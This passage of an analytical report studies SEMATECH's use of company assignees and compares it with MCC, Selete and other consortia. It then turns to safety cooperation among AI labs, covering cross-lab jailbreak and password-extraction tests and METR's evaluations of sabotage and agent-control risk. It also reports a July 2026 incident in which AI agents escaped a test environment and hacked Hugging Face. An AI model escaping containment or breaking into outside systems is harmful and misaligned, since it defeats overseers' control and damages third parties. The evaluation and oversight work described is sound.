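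A well-prepared company would have sent engineers with enough standing and enough friends at home to get a hearing, and its senior managers would have visited them in Austin. It would also have chosen a job for each engineer before the tour ended, preferably one in charge of the technology the engineer had worked on, and set aside time on a production line to try that technology. The record doesn't show any one member doing all of this. IBM came close. Its engineers studied the Austin fab while designing their own, its returning assignees reportedly got good positions, and it reported that it had at least broken even. But IBM was also one of the largest members and had lent SEMATECH one of its first processes, so it would probably have found the results easier to use than most members did, regardless of how well it had prepared.

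## What membership was worth to the firms

In 1992, members mostly gave GAO opinions about whether their dues had paid off. Economists later tried to measure the value of membership. Link, Teece and Finan (1996) asked members what particular projects had been worth to them. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the research budgets of members and nonmembers. Flamm and Wang reworked that comparison with more firms and a longer period.

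### Returns on completed projects

Link, Teece and Finan calculated the members' internal rate of return on a sample of the projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. This is the yearly interest rate a bank would have had to pay on the same money for members to earn as much. They counted only gains to members, excluding any gains to suppliers, nonmembers and chip buyers.

The estimated gains came from a survey. As Flamm and Wang point out, the companies had never consistently tracked what SEMATECH's results were worth, so those that gave a number were partly guessing. If a company would not guess, the researchers entered its benefit as zero. They warned that their estimated rates of return were therefore probably too low.

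The zeros could make a large difference. Suppose ten members each put $1 million into a project, and each gains $400,000 a year for the next five years. Their return is about 29 percent a year. If five of them decline to estimate their gains and are counted as gaining nothing, the calculation shows $10 million going in and $10 million coming out, for a return of zero.

Other features of the method could have pushed the rate up. A sample of completed projects leaves out any that SEMATECH abandoned. A manager who had argued for membership might also overestimate the benefits, or credit SEMATECH with an improvement that the company would have made a year later anyway. These upward errors may not offset any downward ones.

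Link and Finan, in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, noted the "conspicuous absence" of detailed case studies of what companies gained from such research. Even one company's return was hard to estimate. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 press report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, while contributing about $17 million a year to SEMATECH. Intel got back roughly $3 to $4 for each dollar it contributed if those savings built up over four years, or $12 to $18 if they were yearly. Intel would also have improved its yields to some extent without SEMATECH.

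Flamm and Wang put more trust in what members did after the federal subsidy ended in 1996. The members kept paying, and paid more in total than before, so membership was presumably worth at least its cost to the companies that stayed. But this gives only a minimum value, and only for the consortium of the late 1990s, which had changed a good deal since the first assignees returned to their companies.

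### The claim of a 540 percent return

SEMATECH later claimed far more. Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model* reports a speech that Randy Goodall, one of the consortium's directors, gave nearly 20 years after its founding. He said members were earning 540 percent a year on what they put in and had gained $2 billion in value from SEMATECH over the previous five years. These figures are promotional, since Goodall was recommending SEMATECH's way of working to other industries, cities and universities. The article gives no method, costs or list of benefits to support them.

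Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year, which implies that members were paying about $63 million a year if the 540 percent was the gain after subtracting costs, or about $74 million if it was value divided by cost. Both figures are below the roughly $100 million that members had paid each year alongside the federal grant. Dues may have fallen by then, Goodall may have left out some costs, or the $2 billion and the 540 percent may cover different projects. Outsiders couldn't check, because the dues were secret. Semiconductor Digest once had to estimate them by dividing a budget of about $80 million for the international programs by 15 member companies.

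A more serious question is what counted as value. Goodall also said the model had significantly reduced the industry's research expenses, so the total may include research that members avoided paying for. Suppose ten companies share a $10 million project that each would otherwise have done alone. Each pays $1 million and avoids spending $10 million, for a gain of 900 percent. By the same arithmetic, six or seven companies sharing a project would gain about 540 percent. They would show this return even if the research produced nothing useful and no member changed anything in its fabs.

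### Comparing research budgets

Irwin and Klenow used company accounts, which are less open to guesswork than a survey. Their sample covered 71 American firms classified as semiconductor companies, with data up to 1993. It included only six of the 14 original members: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The other eight, such as IBM and Motorola, were left out because their main business was elsewhere. Those eight included four of the six companies that had told GAO they were breaking even or better.

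Before 1988 the six members spent an average of 10.5 percent of sales on research, and from 1988 on they spent 11.4 percent. Nonmembers went from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Members' research budgets thus grew as a share of sales, but much less than those of other firms. Part of the difference could have come from new companies with heavy research spending joining the industry, so Irwin and Klenow used a regression to allow for this and other influences. In simplified notation it is:

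**R(i,t) = b × M(i,t) + c × R(i,t−1) + f(i) + y(t) + a(i,t) + e(i,t)**

R(i,t) is research spending as a percentage of sales at firm i in year t, including any dues to SEMATECH. M is 1 if the firm was a member that year and 0 otherwise. The next term is the firm's research percentage from the previous year, included because companies adjust their budgets gradually. The term f is the firm's own usual level, y covers industry-wide conditions that year, a allows for the firm's age, and e is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is b, the difference that membership made.

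The published estimates of b ranged from about −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as typical and applied it to 1991, when the members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion. They calculated that without SEMATECH those companies would have spent 12 percent of sales on research instead of 10.6 percent, or about $300 million more.

Irwin and Klenow acknowledge limits to their method. It compares members only with nonmembers, whose spending SEMATECH may also have changed. Companies also chose whether to join, and the term f accounts for lasting differences between firms but not for something else that changed at the members around 1988. Research spending as a share of sales can also fall because sales rise, and members' sales per employee grew faster than nonmembers' after 1988. Irwin and Klenow got similar results, however, when they divided research spending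 by assets instead of sales.

They also asked all 14 current and former members whether SEMATECH had changed their research budgets. Only five replied. Two said it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient, and three said it had made no difference to the total. Those three had paid their dues out of an unchanged budget, so spending on their own research must have fallen by the amount of the dues.

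### Errors in the first estimate

When Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data, they found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Another 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors. They also found that Irwin and Klenow had switched two sets of results in their main table, so the figures labeled as shares of sales were shares of assets.

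With the labels corrected, the published estimates for the full period were −1.53 points when large firms were given more weight and −1.04 when all firms were weighted equally. Flamm and Wang reproduced the first but said the second should have been −0.01. The two versions have the same digits, so one pair of authors probably misplaced a decimal point. Flamm and Wang's version looks more likely, because the equal-weight estimate was again close to zero, at 0.07, when they included only companies that made or designed integrated circuits. The fall in research spending therefore depends on giving large companies more weight, and with only six members in the sample, two or three of them could account for most of it.

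Among those same companies, the estimate that gave large firms more weight was −1.2 points. Each year's budget depends partly on the previous year's, with a coefficient of 0.36, so the effect builds up over time to −1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.36), a long-run fall of about 1.9 percent of sales.

The regression also had a technical flaw. Estimating each firm's usual level alongside its previous year's spending biases the results when the data cover few years. Flamm and Wang corrected for this by analyzing changes from year to year and using older data to predict the previous year's change. For integrated circuit manufacturers, the weighted estimate was then 0.05 points, with a margin of error of more than two points either way. This is compatible with both no effect and the original estimate.

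Adding 46 companies and extending the data to 1998 did not settle the question, because the estimates changed with the choice of firms and years, and most had wide margins of error. Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that the model did not describe the industry well. Their conclusion is fair, and it leaves little support for $300 million as an estimate of the reduction.

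Horrigan's dissertation offers a partial check on the companies missing from Irwin and Klenow's sample. He studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. According to Flamm and Wang, prices rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products (IBM, Digital Equipment, Rockwell, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T). None of these five was in Irwin and Klenow's sample. Flamm and Wang also report that prices moved little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors had little way of knowing whether a company's fabs would use a result.

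### Less duplication or less research

If members did spend less, they may simply have stopped repeating one another's work. Irwin and Klenow favored this explanation, which they called the "sharing" hypothesis. Its logic fits in a short formula, again simplified:

**E = R + k × S**

A firm's effective research, E = R + k × S, is all the useful research it can draw on. R is what the firm spends on its own research, S is what SEMATECH spends, and k is how useful each SEMATECH dollar is to the firm. The firm can cut R by k × S and still have the same E as before. Irwin and Klenow suggested that k was low for firms that left and perhaps higher for large firms, which had more influence over the program.

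The formula also helps check the $300 million estimate. SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. For six companies to save a combined $300 million, each would have had to cut an average of at least 25 cents of its own research for every dollar SEMATECH spent. LSI Logic and Micron are unlikely to have saved that much, since they were about to leave because the program did not suit them. The other four would have had to save even more to make up the difference, which is another reason to think the estimate is too high.

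Irwin and Klenow's alternative to the sharing hypothesis was the "commitment" hypothesis, that SEMATECH bound companies to fund research that would also help competitors and that each would otherwise have left to others. This should have raised members' spending, by at most the 1 percent of sales they owed in dues. Irwin and Klenow argued that a fall in spending favored sharing, and that sharing did not justify a public subsidy because companies profit from it anyway. But a fall does not rule out commitment, because both effects can operate at once, with the savings from sharing outweighing the extra spending from commitment. Flamm and Wang add that in standard economic models, companies that set their research budgets jointly may spend less if little of their knowledge leaks to competitors.

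Sharing research does not always reduce spending, either. The formula assumes that SEMATECH's work could replace a company's own, but the two may be complements, each making the other more valuable. Katz and Ordover (1990) noted that other firms' research can encourage a company to do more of its own for this reason. Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must finish the same preliminary projects before each can develop something of its own. Suppose the preliminary work costs $30 million, each company's own project costs another $20 million, and each expects $45 million in revenue. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $45 million, so neither would start. If they split the preliminary work, each would spend $35 million and both would go ahead, raising their total research spending from zero to $70 million.

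Members may also simply have done less research. A company might have used SEMATECH as an excuse to trim its research budget, or overestimated what it would get from the consortium. Its accounts would not distinguish such a cut from an efficient saving, and either would raise profits at first. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership raised profits by 5 to 7 percent of sales, about four times what the saving on research could explain, so most of the rise must have had other causes. Productivity would be a better test, because it should eventually suffer if a company has cut useful work, but it varied so much from year to year that Irwin and Klenow called their estimates "uninformative".

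### Whether the savings weakened absorption

Cohen and Levinthal argue that companies learn from outsiders by doing research themselves. If they are right, even an efficient saving on a company's own research is risky, because it leaves fewer people able to understand and use SEMATECH's results. The formula above keeps k constant when a company cuts its own research, but by their argument k should fall.

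Suppose a chipmaker spends $150 million a year on its own research, and SEMATECH then starts to spend $200 million a year. If k is 0.25, each SEMATECH dollar is worth 25 cents of the chipmaker's own research, or $50 million in total, so the chipmaker cuts its own budget to $100 million. By that estimate, its effective research is still $150 million. But if the smaller staff can use only 20 cents of each SEMATECH dollar, the total is $140 million. The company may not notice the loss for several years, until it receives a result that nobody on its staff knows how to use.

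How much a company loses by cutting its own work depends on what it cuts. Fourteen companies don't each need to run the same endurance test on the same etching machine, and a member that stopped running it would lose little if it kept the engineers who understood etching. If it closed its etching group, it might not be able to judge SEMATECH's next report on the subject, and a returning assignee would have no colleagues to work with. About 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Work this close to production overlaps most with what a company's own process engineers do, and they are also the people most likely to install the results.

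Evidence from other consortia makes the concern more plausible. Sakakibara reports in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* that Japanese companies in research consortia customarily set up in-house groups to absorb and use the results. Evidence from both Japan and the United States suggests that research-intensive companies gained more from taking part. Sakakibara also found that companies raised their own research spending when their partners had different kinds of knowledge, since they then had more to learn. Companies with similar abilities were more likely to join to share costs. SEMATECH's members had similar abilities, so some fall in their research spending would not be surprising.

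None of the studies of SEMATECH tests whether members that saved on their own research became less likely to adopt the consortium's later results. Link, Teece and Finan did not try to measure SEMATECH's effect on members' own research spending. Irwin and Klenow, and Flamm and Wang, measured spending but not adoption. The closest thing to evidence is that in 1998 research spending jumped across the industry but rose much less at member companies. Flamm and Wang speculated that SEMATECH's earlier work had let members "hang back" while other companies caught up. Members might also have come to depend on the consortium. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether the companies that had cut their own research most by the early 1990s installed fewer of SEMATECH's later results.

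### Separating out the assignees

These studies also can't show what the assignees contributed. In the regressions, M is 1 for every member, and every member sent assignees, attended workshops, received reports and had early access to equipment, so the estimate of b combines the effects of all four. Using the number of assignees instead of M would help only a little, because the companies that lent the most people also tended to pay the most dues and to have the most fabs in which to try out the consortium's results.

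A better approach would be the test suggested earlier, which asks whether firms adopted more of the results that their own assignees had worked on. For all firms and projects together, it could take this form:

**A(i,p) = b × H(i,p) + w × V(i,p) + f(i) + g(p) + e(i,p)**

A is 1 if firm i adopted the result of project p, and H is 1 if the firm had an assignee on that project. V is 1 if the firm had asked for the project before it began. The term f accounts for firms that adopted many results of all kinds, g for results that were useful to every firm, and e for chance. The coefficient b is the difference in adoption associated with having an assignee on the project.

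V accounts for companies sending engineers to projects they already cared about. SEMATECH should have had the records to measure it once Spencer made members declare their votes, but a vote shows only that a company was interested, not how strongly. Cases in which chance decided who worked on what would be more convincing evidence. For example, SEMATECH rotated some assignees to meet its own staffing needs, and some applicants turned down its offers for family reasons. A researcher could also compare companies whose assignees returned with those whose assignees resigned at the end of their tours. If both groups adopted SEMATECH's results to the same extent, contact during the project probably mattered more than the engineer's return.

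There would have been enough cases to compare how often firms adopted results from projects with and without their own assignees. In early 1991, SEMATECH had 14 members and 54 projects, which makes 756 combinations of firm and project. If firms had assignees on 150 of these and adopted the results in 40 percent of them, against 30 percent of the rest, the difference would be a little over twice its standard error. The real uncertainty would be greater, because this calculation treats the combinations as independent, and a company that installs one new machine often has to install others.

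Economists have done a similar analysis on a larger scale. Sakakibara assembled records of 237 government-sponsored consortia in Japan, with 3,021 pairings of a company and a project. The records include companies' patents in the targeted fields before, during and after each project, and also cover companies that did not take part. From these records, Branstetter and Sakakibara estimated that joining one more project a year raised a company's patents per research dollar by 4 to 8 percent. But patents are a poor measure of changes in a fab, and the records don't show which engineers the companies sent. A study of SEMATECH's assignees would need the same kind of records for individual people, along with the members' lists of what they had installed.

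## How other research consortia staffed themselves

If assignees transfer results to member firms better than hired staff do through reports and workshops, members should have used more of the results from consortia that relied more on assignees. The closest comparison with SEMATECH is the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a computer research consortium that began work in Austin in 1983. Several of its members, including Motorola and National Semiconductor, later helped found SEMATECH, but MCC hired most of its researchers instead of taking them on assignment from member firms.

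### MCC's hired researchers

William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, led the effort to create MCC in response to Japanese competition. Cassiman (1998), in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability*, describes MCC's four research programs: computer-aided design, packaging, software and advanced computer architecture. Each member paid for at least one program and received results only from the programs it paid for. MCC was to take ideas from basic research to advanced development, and the members would then turn them into products.

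In 1986, about 65 percent of MCC's researchers had come from companies outside the consortium, about 20 percent from universities and government laboratories, and about 15 percent from member companies. Cassiman quotes these figures from a history of MCC by David Gibson and Everett Rogers. They describe where people had worked before, so the 15 percent may include some who had resigned from a member firm to join MCC. At most about 15 percent were therefore on loan from members, compared with about 60 percent of SEMATECH's technical staff.

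MCC first asked its members to nominate candidates to direct its programs, but according to George Black, its first vice president for human resources, the interviews "did not uncover enough people of sufficient quality" to fill all the posts. The members may have held back their best researchers, or they may have employed few people who did long-range research. MCC then began to recruit elsewhere. Nine in ten of the researchers who received an offer after visiting Austin accepted it, and by 1986 almost half of the research staff had doctorates.

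Cassiman offers an economic explanation for this success. Able researchers want to choose their own projects, and a university lets them. A company can't credibly promise the same freedom, because once a researcher has joined, its managers will be tempted to push for quick profits. In a consortium the managers interfere less, since each member leaves the tedious work of examining projects to the others. In simplified notation, the members can expect a project to bring them, before costs:

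**V = [P + (1 − P) × α] × G**

G is the value of the members' preferred project, and it is higher when a more able researcher does the work. P is the chance that the members learn enough about the possible projects to choose one themselves. α is the chance that a researcher who is free to choose would pick the one the members prefer anyway.

Suppose the best project is worth $10 million with an outstanding researcher and $6 million with an average one, and α is 0.5. A single company that examines everything has a P of 1 and attracts only the average researcher, so it expects $6 million. If a consortium's P is 0.4, and that is low enough to attract the outstanding researcher, its members expect (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) × $10 million, or $7 million, which is $1 million more than the single company expects with its greater control.

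The model leaves out technology transfer, since it assumes that members can use whatever a project produces. It does suggest that borrowing staff makes it easier for member companies to interfere, because assignees tell them what is happening inside the consortium. That mattered little at SEMATECH, where members chose the projects anyway, but it might have put off the researchers MCC most wanted.

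### What members did with MCC's results

Sung and Gibson's *Knowledge and Technology Transfer* reports that by 1991 MCC had spent about $350 million of its members' money, received 56 patents, or one for every $6.25 million, and issued more than 50 licenses. Ham and colleagues count 89 patents at SEMATECH between 1989 and 1996, when by their budget figures it spent nearly $1.6 billion, or about $17.5 million per patent. MCC, which had few borrowed staff, therefore spent a little over a third as much per patent, but it was looking for inventions, while much of SEMATECH's money went into making existing machines more reliable. A patent also doesn't show that any member used the result. Licenses are better evidence of use, but Sung and Gibson don't report how many went to members or led to products.

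Accounts of what the members got from MCC are mostly unfavorable. In 1992 the National Academies reported that some members were worried about MCC's apparent difficulty in producing technology they could sell. They said the large share of outsiders on its staff appeared to have hindered transfer, and suggested that staff on loan might be SEMATECH's "most important asset in technology transfer". No other source makes the case for borrowing staff so directly, but the report gives no figures or examples to support it. The report also mentions another possible cause, which is that MCC planned its projects to last 6 to 10 years. Work that began in 1983 was therefore due to finish between 1989 and 1993, and members were complaining about some of it before it was complete.

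Secrecy may also have slowed transfer. Lannan, writing in The Scientist four years after MCC's creation, described severe restraints on sharing information, both within the consortium and with outsiders. These restraints existed even though hired researchers had no home firm's secrets to protect. Members thought secrecy would help them against foreign competitors, and MCC's president, Bobby Inman, was a former director of the National Security Agency. MCC probably needed some internal barriers anyway, since each member had rights only to the programs it had paid for.

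In 1987 MCC's members moved authority over the consortium from their headquarters to the managers of their operating divisions. These managers could put the results into products, and the members hoped that paying for the research would lead them to value and use it. According to Cassiman, the divisions then demanded results within one to three years and expected finished packages. Researchers lost funding and the freedom to choose projects, and annual staff turnover rose from 3 percent to 20 percent. It reached 30 percent in 1990, when a new chief executive began to evaluate each program as a separate profit center.

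Cassiman takes the departures as support for his model. The departures do fit it, but in these years MCC also changed chief executives twice, its members were short of money, and the Japanese computer project that had alarmed them came to seem less threatening.

Turnover hurts a consortium of direct hires more than one of assignees. With two-year tours, about half the assignees leave every year, a far larger share than MCC lost in its worst year. But most assignees are supposed to take their knowledge to a member firm, while a researcher who resigned from MCC could take it anywhere.

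MCC next tried spinning off companies. Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* explains that in 1990 the consortium decided its technology was good but was not earning its members enough. It created four companies, whose products included software for moving data between incompatible systems and a holographic storage device. A spin-off, like an assignee's return, can move people along with the technology, but to a new firm rather than a member firm. Cassiman adds that MCC encouraged spin-offs when members did not want to commercialize a technology themselves, so each of the four was probably built on a result that no member took up. By the mid-1990s MCC had decided that spin-offs were distracting it from research, and it returned to collaborative projects.

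### What people at MCC thought mattered

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied technology transfer from MCC for years. In *R&D consortia and technology transfer*, Gibson, Smilor and Avery (1989) sorted the differences between a consortium and its members into several kinds, including values, time pressure and how each evaluated work. A consortium also looks for results useful to many companies, while each company wants an answer to its own problem. An assignee would have experienced both sides of these differences, but a researcher MCC had hired from a university would have known the members mainly as customers.

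In *Technology transfer in multi-organizational environments*, Smilor and Gibson (1991) drew on interviews, archives and a survey, and concluded that four variables were central to transfer: communication, or how directly and how well people exchange information; distance, both cultural and physical; equivocality, or how vague a technology and its uses are; and motivation, which includes both rewards for taking part in transfer and people's sense that it matters.

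Sung and Gibson describe a survey of 430 people connected with MCC. They included its scientists and managers, the assignees and company representatives who worked there, and the members' employees who sat on its board and advisory panels. The 146 who replied, or 34 percent, answered 61 questions about what helped or hindered transfer. Sung and Gibson combined the answers into average ratings for 16 items, of which these are a selection:

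| Item | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Person-to-person contacts | 5.66 |
| Concreteness of the technology | 5.57 |
| Understanding the nature of the business | 5.29 |
| Knowing whom to contact | 4.68 |
| Incentives for transfer | 4.56 |
| A transfer office or committee | 3.92 |
| A product champion | 3.13 |
| Joint research programs | 2.38 |

Personal contact ranked first, as it did for five of the seven SEMATECH executives GAO interviewed. But its lead over concreteness is small enough to be due to chance, and a consortium can make its technology more concrete without borrowing staff.

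The low rating for product champions is harder to reconcile with the case for assignees. Champions push for a technology, as SEMATECH's returning engineers were supposed to do. People at MCC may have had little experience of champions, since so few of their colleagues were going back to a member firm. Or they may have found that enthusiasm achieved little when a technology was still vague.

The survey gives only limited support to the four variables. Sung and Gibson used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to rate alike, and found four groups that matched the earlier list. By their figures, these groups together account for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

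Sung and Gibson then divided the respondents into four clusters. One, with 38 people, combined good communication and strong motivation with little distance and little equivocality, and another, with 31 people, had the opposite pattern. They used the clusters to build a grid that predicts where transfer is most likely to succeed. But the clusters group people by opinion, and Sung and Gibson did not match them to technologies that members had adopted or ignored, so the grid's predictions are plausible but untested. They also did not check whether assignees and direct hires answered differently.

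### Consortia that relied on borrowed engineers

Japan's VLSI Project received government money from 1976 to 1980 and brought together five rivals: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba. They did some of the work in a shared laboratory and some in their own laboratories. An engineer who came home from the shared laboratory could therefore find colleagues already working on related problems, which should help a company absorb results, according to the theory of absorptive capacity. Ham and colleagues write that the companies were coerced into collaborating, so an unusual willingness to share can't explain why they joined. The project has a high reputation, but Ham and colleagues consider its direct effects on the companies "far from clear".

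The International 300mm Initiative, a SEMATECH subsidiary that opened in Austin in late 1995, relied most on borrowed staff. It tested machines for silicon wafers 300 millimeters across, a larger size that chipmakers planned to adopt. Assignees filled about 90 percent of its technical posts. It had about 68 staff in all and 13 founding members, so the average member company had fewer than five people there.

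All six of the initiative's American founders had belonged to SEMATECH. They had seen how assignees worked out there, and they chose to rely on them even more heavily in a venture that the members alone paid for. That choice is better evidence than their praise that assignees worked well, but they may have had other reasons for it. The initiative began as an 18-month project, and few good engineers would leave a permanent job for one that might last only 18 months. It also rented clean-room space from SEMATECH, so it needed fewer permanent staff than a separate laboratory would have.

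In early 1996, ten Japanese chipmakers set up their own consortium for the same purpose, Semiconductor Leading Edge Technologies (Selete). It had a staff of about 150, and engineers on assignment from the members did most of its testing. They worked mainly in a central clean room at a Hitachi laboratory, while the American initiative ran about half its tests at suppliers' plants. Selete's engineers could spend up to nine months on a machine, compared with a maximum of six in the American initiative. They also tested each machine as part of a sequence of production steps and sent the supplier a weekly report that might suggest improvements.

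Both programs relied on assignees, but engineers probably learned different things in each. At Selete, people from rival chipmakers worked on the same line and could see how one step affected the next. An American assignee at a supplier's plant worked beside the people who had built the machine, but was likely to see less of the other members. Selete's shared site also made suppliers' secrets harder to protect, so Selete put up temporary barriers between similar machines and moved some tests to the suppliers.

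Samsung, a Korean chipmaker, was a client of Selete and placed several assignees there, though it owned no shares and had no formal say in the research. A company can therefore learn through its assignees without helping to run the host organization. Imec, a Belgian research center, also takes in resident engineers from companies that do not own it.

The record up to 1998 does not show how well assignees in either 300-millimeter program carried results home. An industry slump and delays in the machines had pushed high-volume production back to 2002. Texas Instruments had a new fab standing empty while the company waited for a complete set of equipment. An engineer who went home in 1998 knowing one of these machines thoroughly might have had nowhere to use that knowledge for four years, and by then the supplier could have replaced the model.

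Some consortia try to get the benefit of assignees without moving anyone. In the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which chipmakers and the Semiconductor Research Corporation set up in 2005 to find a successor to the present type of transistor, companies appoint liaisons to work with university researchers. These liaisons follow the research and champion new ideas within their own firms, according to the grant database Grantome's summary of a study that used the corporation's archives and 38 interviews. Because liaisons stay with their companies, the companies don't have to arrange their return. But a liaison who follows an experiment from outside will pick up less tacit knowledge than an assignee who spends two years performing it.

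### Why the comparison is weak

The four consortia with usable staffing figures differed in much else:

| Consortium | Technical staff on loan | Main work | Yearly budget | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | At most about 15% | Long-term computer research | About $60 million | Almost none |
| SEMATECH | About 60% | Chip manufacturing and equipment | About $200 million | Half |
| International 300mm Initiative | About 90% | Testing equipment | $24 million | None |
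| Selete | Most of those doing tests | Testing and developing equipment | $56 million | None |

The consortia that borrowed more people also did work closer to production, and the two are probably connected. A chipmaker employs many engineers who can test an etching machine and can spare one for two years, but it may have nobody suitable for a ten-year project in computer architecture. Results close to production are also easier to use, whoever produced them, so MCC's poor record could be due to its staffing, its subject or both.

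Nobody has measured how much of each consortium's work its members adopted, so the consortia can't yet be ranked by success in transfer. Even if four consortia ranked in exactly the same order on borrowed staff and on transfer, the match would not prove much, because chance alone would produce it once in 24 times.

Companies also organize joint research according to their relations with one another. In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski examined contracts from many consortia and found that direct competitors were more likely to outsource their joint research. Firms that trust one another may lend more people and also use more of the results, even if the lending does not cause the use.

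Comparing programs within MCC would remove some of these problems. Its four programs shared a site, a president and a set of secrecy rules, but each had its own sponsors and staff. If the programs with more people from member firms had more of their results adopted, differences in leadership or location could not explain the pattern. The programs would still have differed in how close their work was to a product, so the best test would compare projects of similar length in the same program.

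Drawing on SEMATECH's experience, CSIS nevertheless urged the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the research consortium that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 called for, to use company assignees as well as permanent staff. Writing before the center existed, CSIS expected it to have a core facility with its own staff, linked to regional research centers. It said that using assignees would work only if companies sent their top talent. MCC's experience supports that condition more clearly than the advice itself, because MCC had asked its members for good people before it hired outsiders, and the members had not offered enough.

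## What AI labs already exchange on safety

The leading AI labs are rivals, as SEMATECH's members were, and each employs safety researchers, who try to prevent AI models from doing serious harm, either through misuse or because a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. By late 2026 labs had tested one another's models, shown unpublished material to the same outside evaluators and hired one another's researchers.

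AI labs do not seem to have lent safety researchers to competitors or swapped them temporarily, as there is no public sign of either. A private loan is possible, but labs have been quick to announce smaller steps. For example, The Next Web reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a Safety Fellowship in April 2026 that invites external researchers to do independent safety work at the lab. The fellowship offers visiting posts rather than an exchange with a rival lab.

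OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three also plan a joint standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could set common definitions for safety tests, as the suppliers' association did for chipmaking when it defined the six states of a machine's time.

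### The cross-lab tests of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) reported in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* that its staff accessed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through the public interface for outside developers. Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests, so testers had slightly more access than a customer but much less than an employee.

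In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models got perfect scores, as did o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The Claude models did worse than o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in turn and found no serious misalignment, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

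It is hard to identify anything that changed as a result of the exchange. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its own research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5. But it had launched GPT-5 in early August, before either lab published its findings, so most of that work must already have been under way. The exchange more convincingly improved the tests, since Anthropic had scenarios in areas that OpenAI did not prioritize, such as whistleblowing, and OpenAI re-examined some of its own evaluations.

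When OpenAI tested Claude, it could count the model's refusals but could not see the training that produced them. OpenAI also warned that its unfamiliarity with Anthropic's models made exact comparisons unfair. SEMATECH's blind benchmarking had the same limit, since a member could learn from the figures that it was behind but not why.

### One evaluator in several labs

Much more unpublished material has gone to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. An early case was Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, who judged the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released METR's independent review along with the report. METR's access then grew:

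| When | Company | What METR could use | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public evidence about the control of AI agents | Non-public evidence, but with no editorial control over the report |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Work on OpenAI's premises over six days, to study one incident | Sensitive details |
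| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | A private version of its August risk report and extensive other data | Any non-public information |

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of four competing AI companies and then a public one. Its staff therefore saw unpublished evidence from all four, which probably no employee of those companies had done. An evaluator who knows how three labs monitor their agents can ask the fourth better questions without revealing a secret. But unlike SEMATECH's assignees, who had a duty to pass on what they learned to their home firms, METR works for the public and has no duty to tell any lab what it learned from the others.

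The summer visit followed a break-in in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, went to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The three visitors worked at most 18 working days between them over the six-day visit, while a single SEMATECH assignee worked about 500 in a two-year tour.

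Anthropic made heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". AT&T had similarly let selected people work with the memory process it lent SEMATECH while keeping it from competitors.

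In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Safety researchers at other labs can read that conclusion, but not the redacted evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which would help them judge whether the same was happening at their own labs.

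### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them worked with outside organizations as part of their jobs. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni coordinated with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which today largely means keeping their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, readable.

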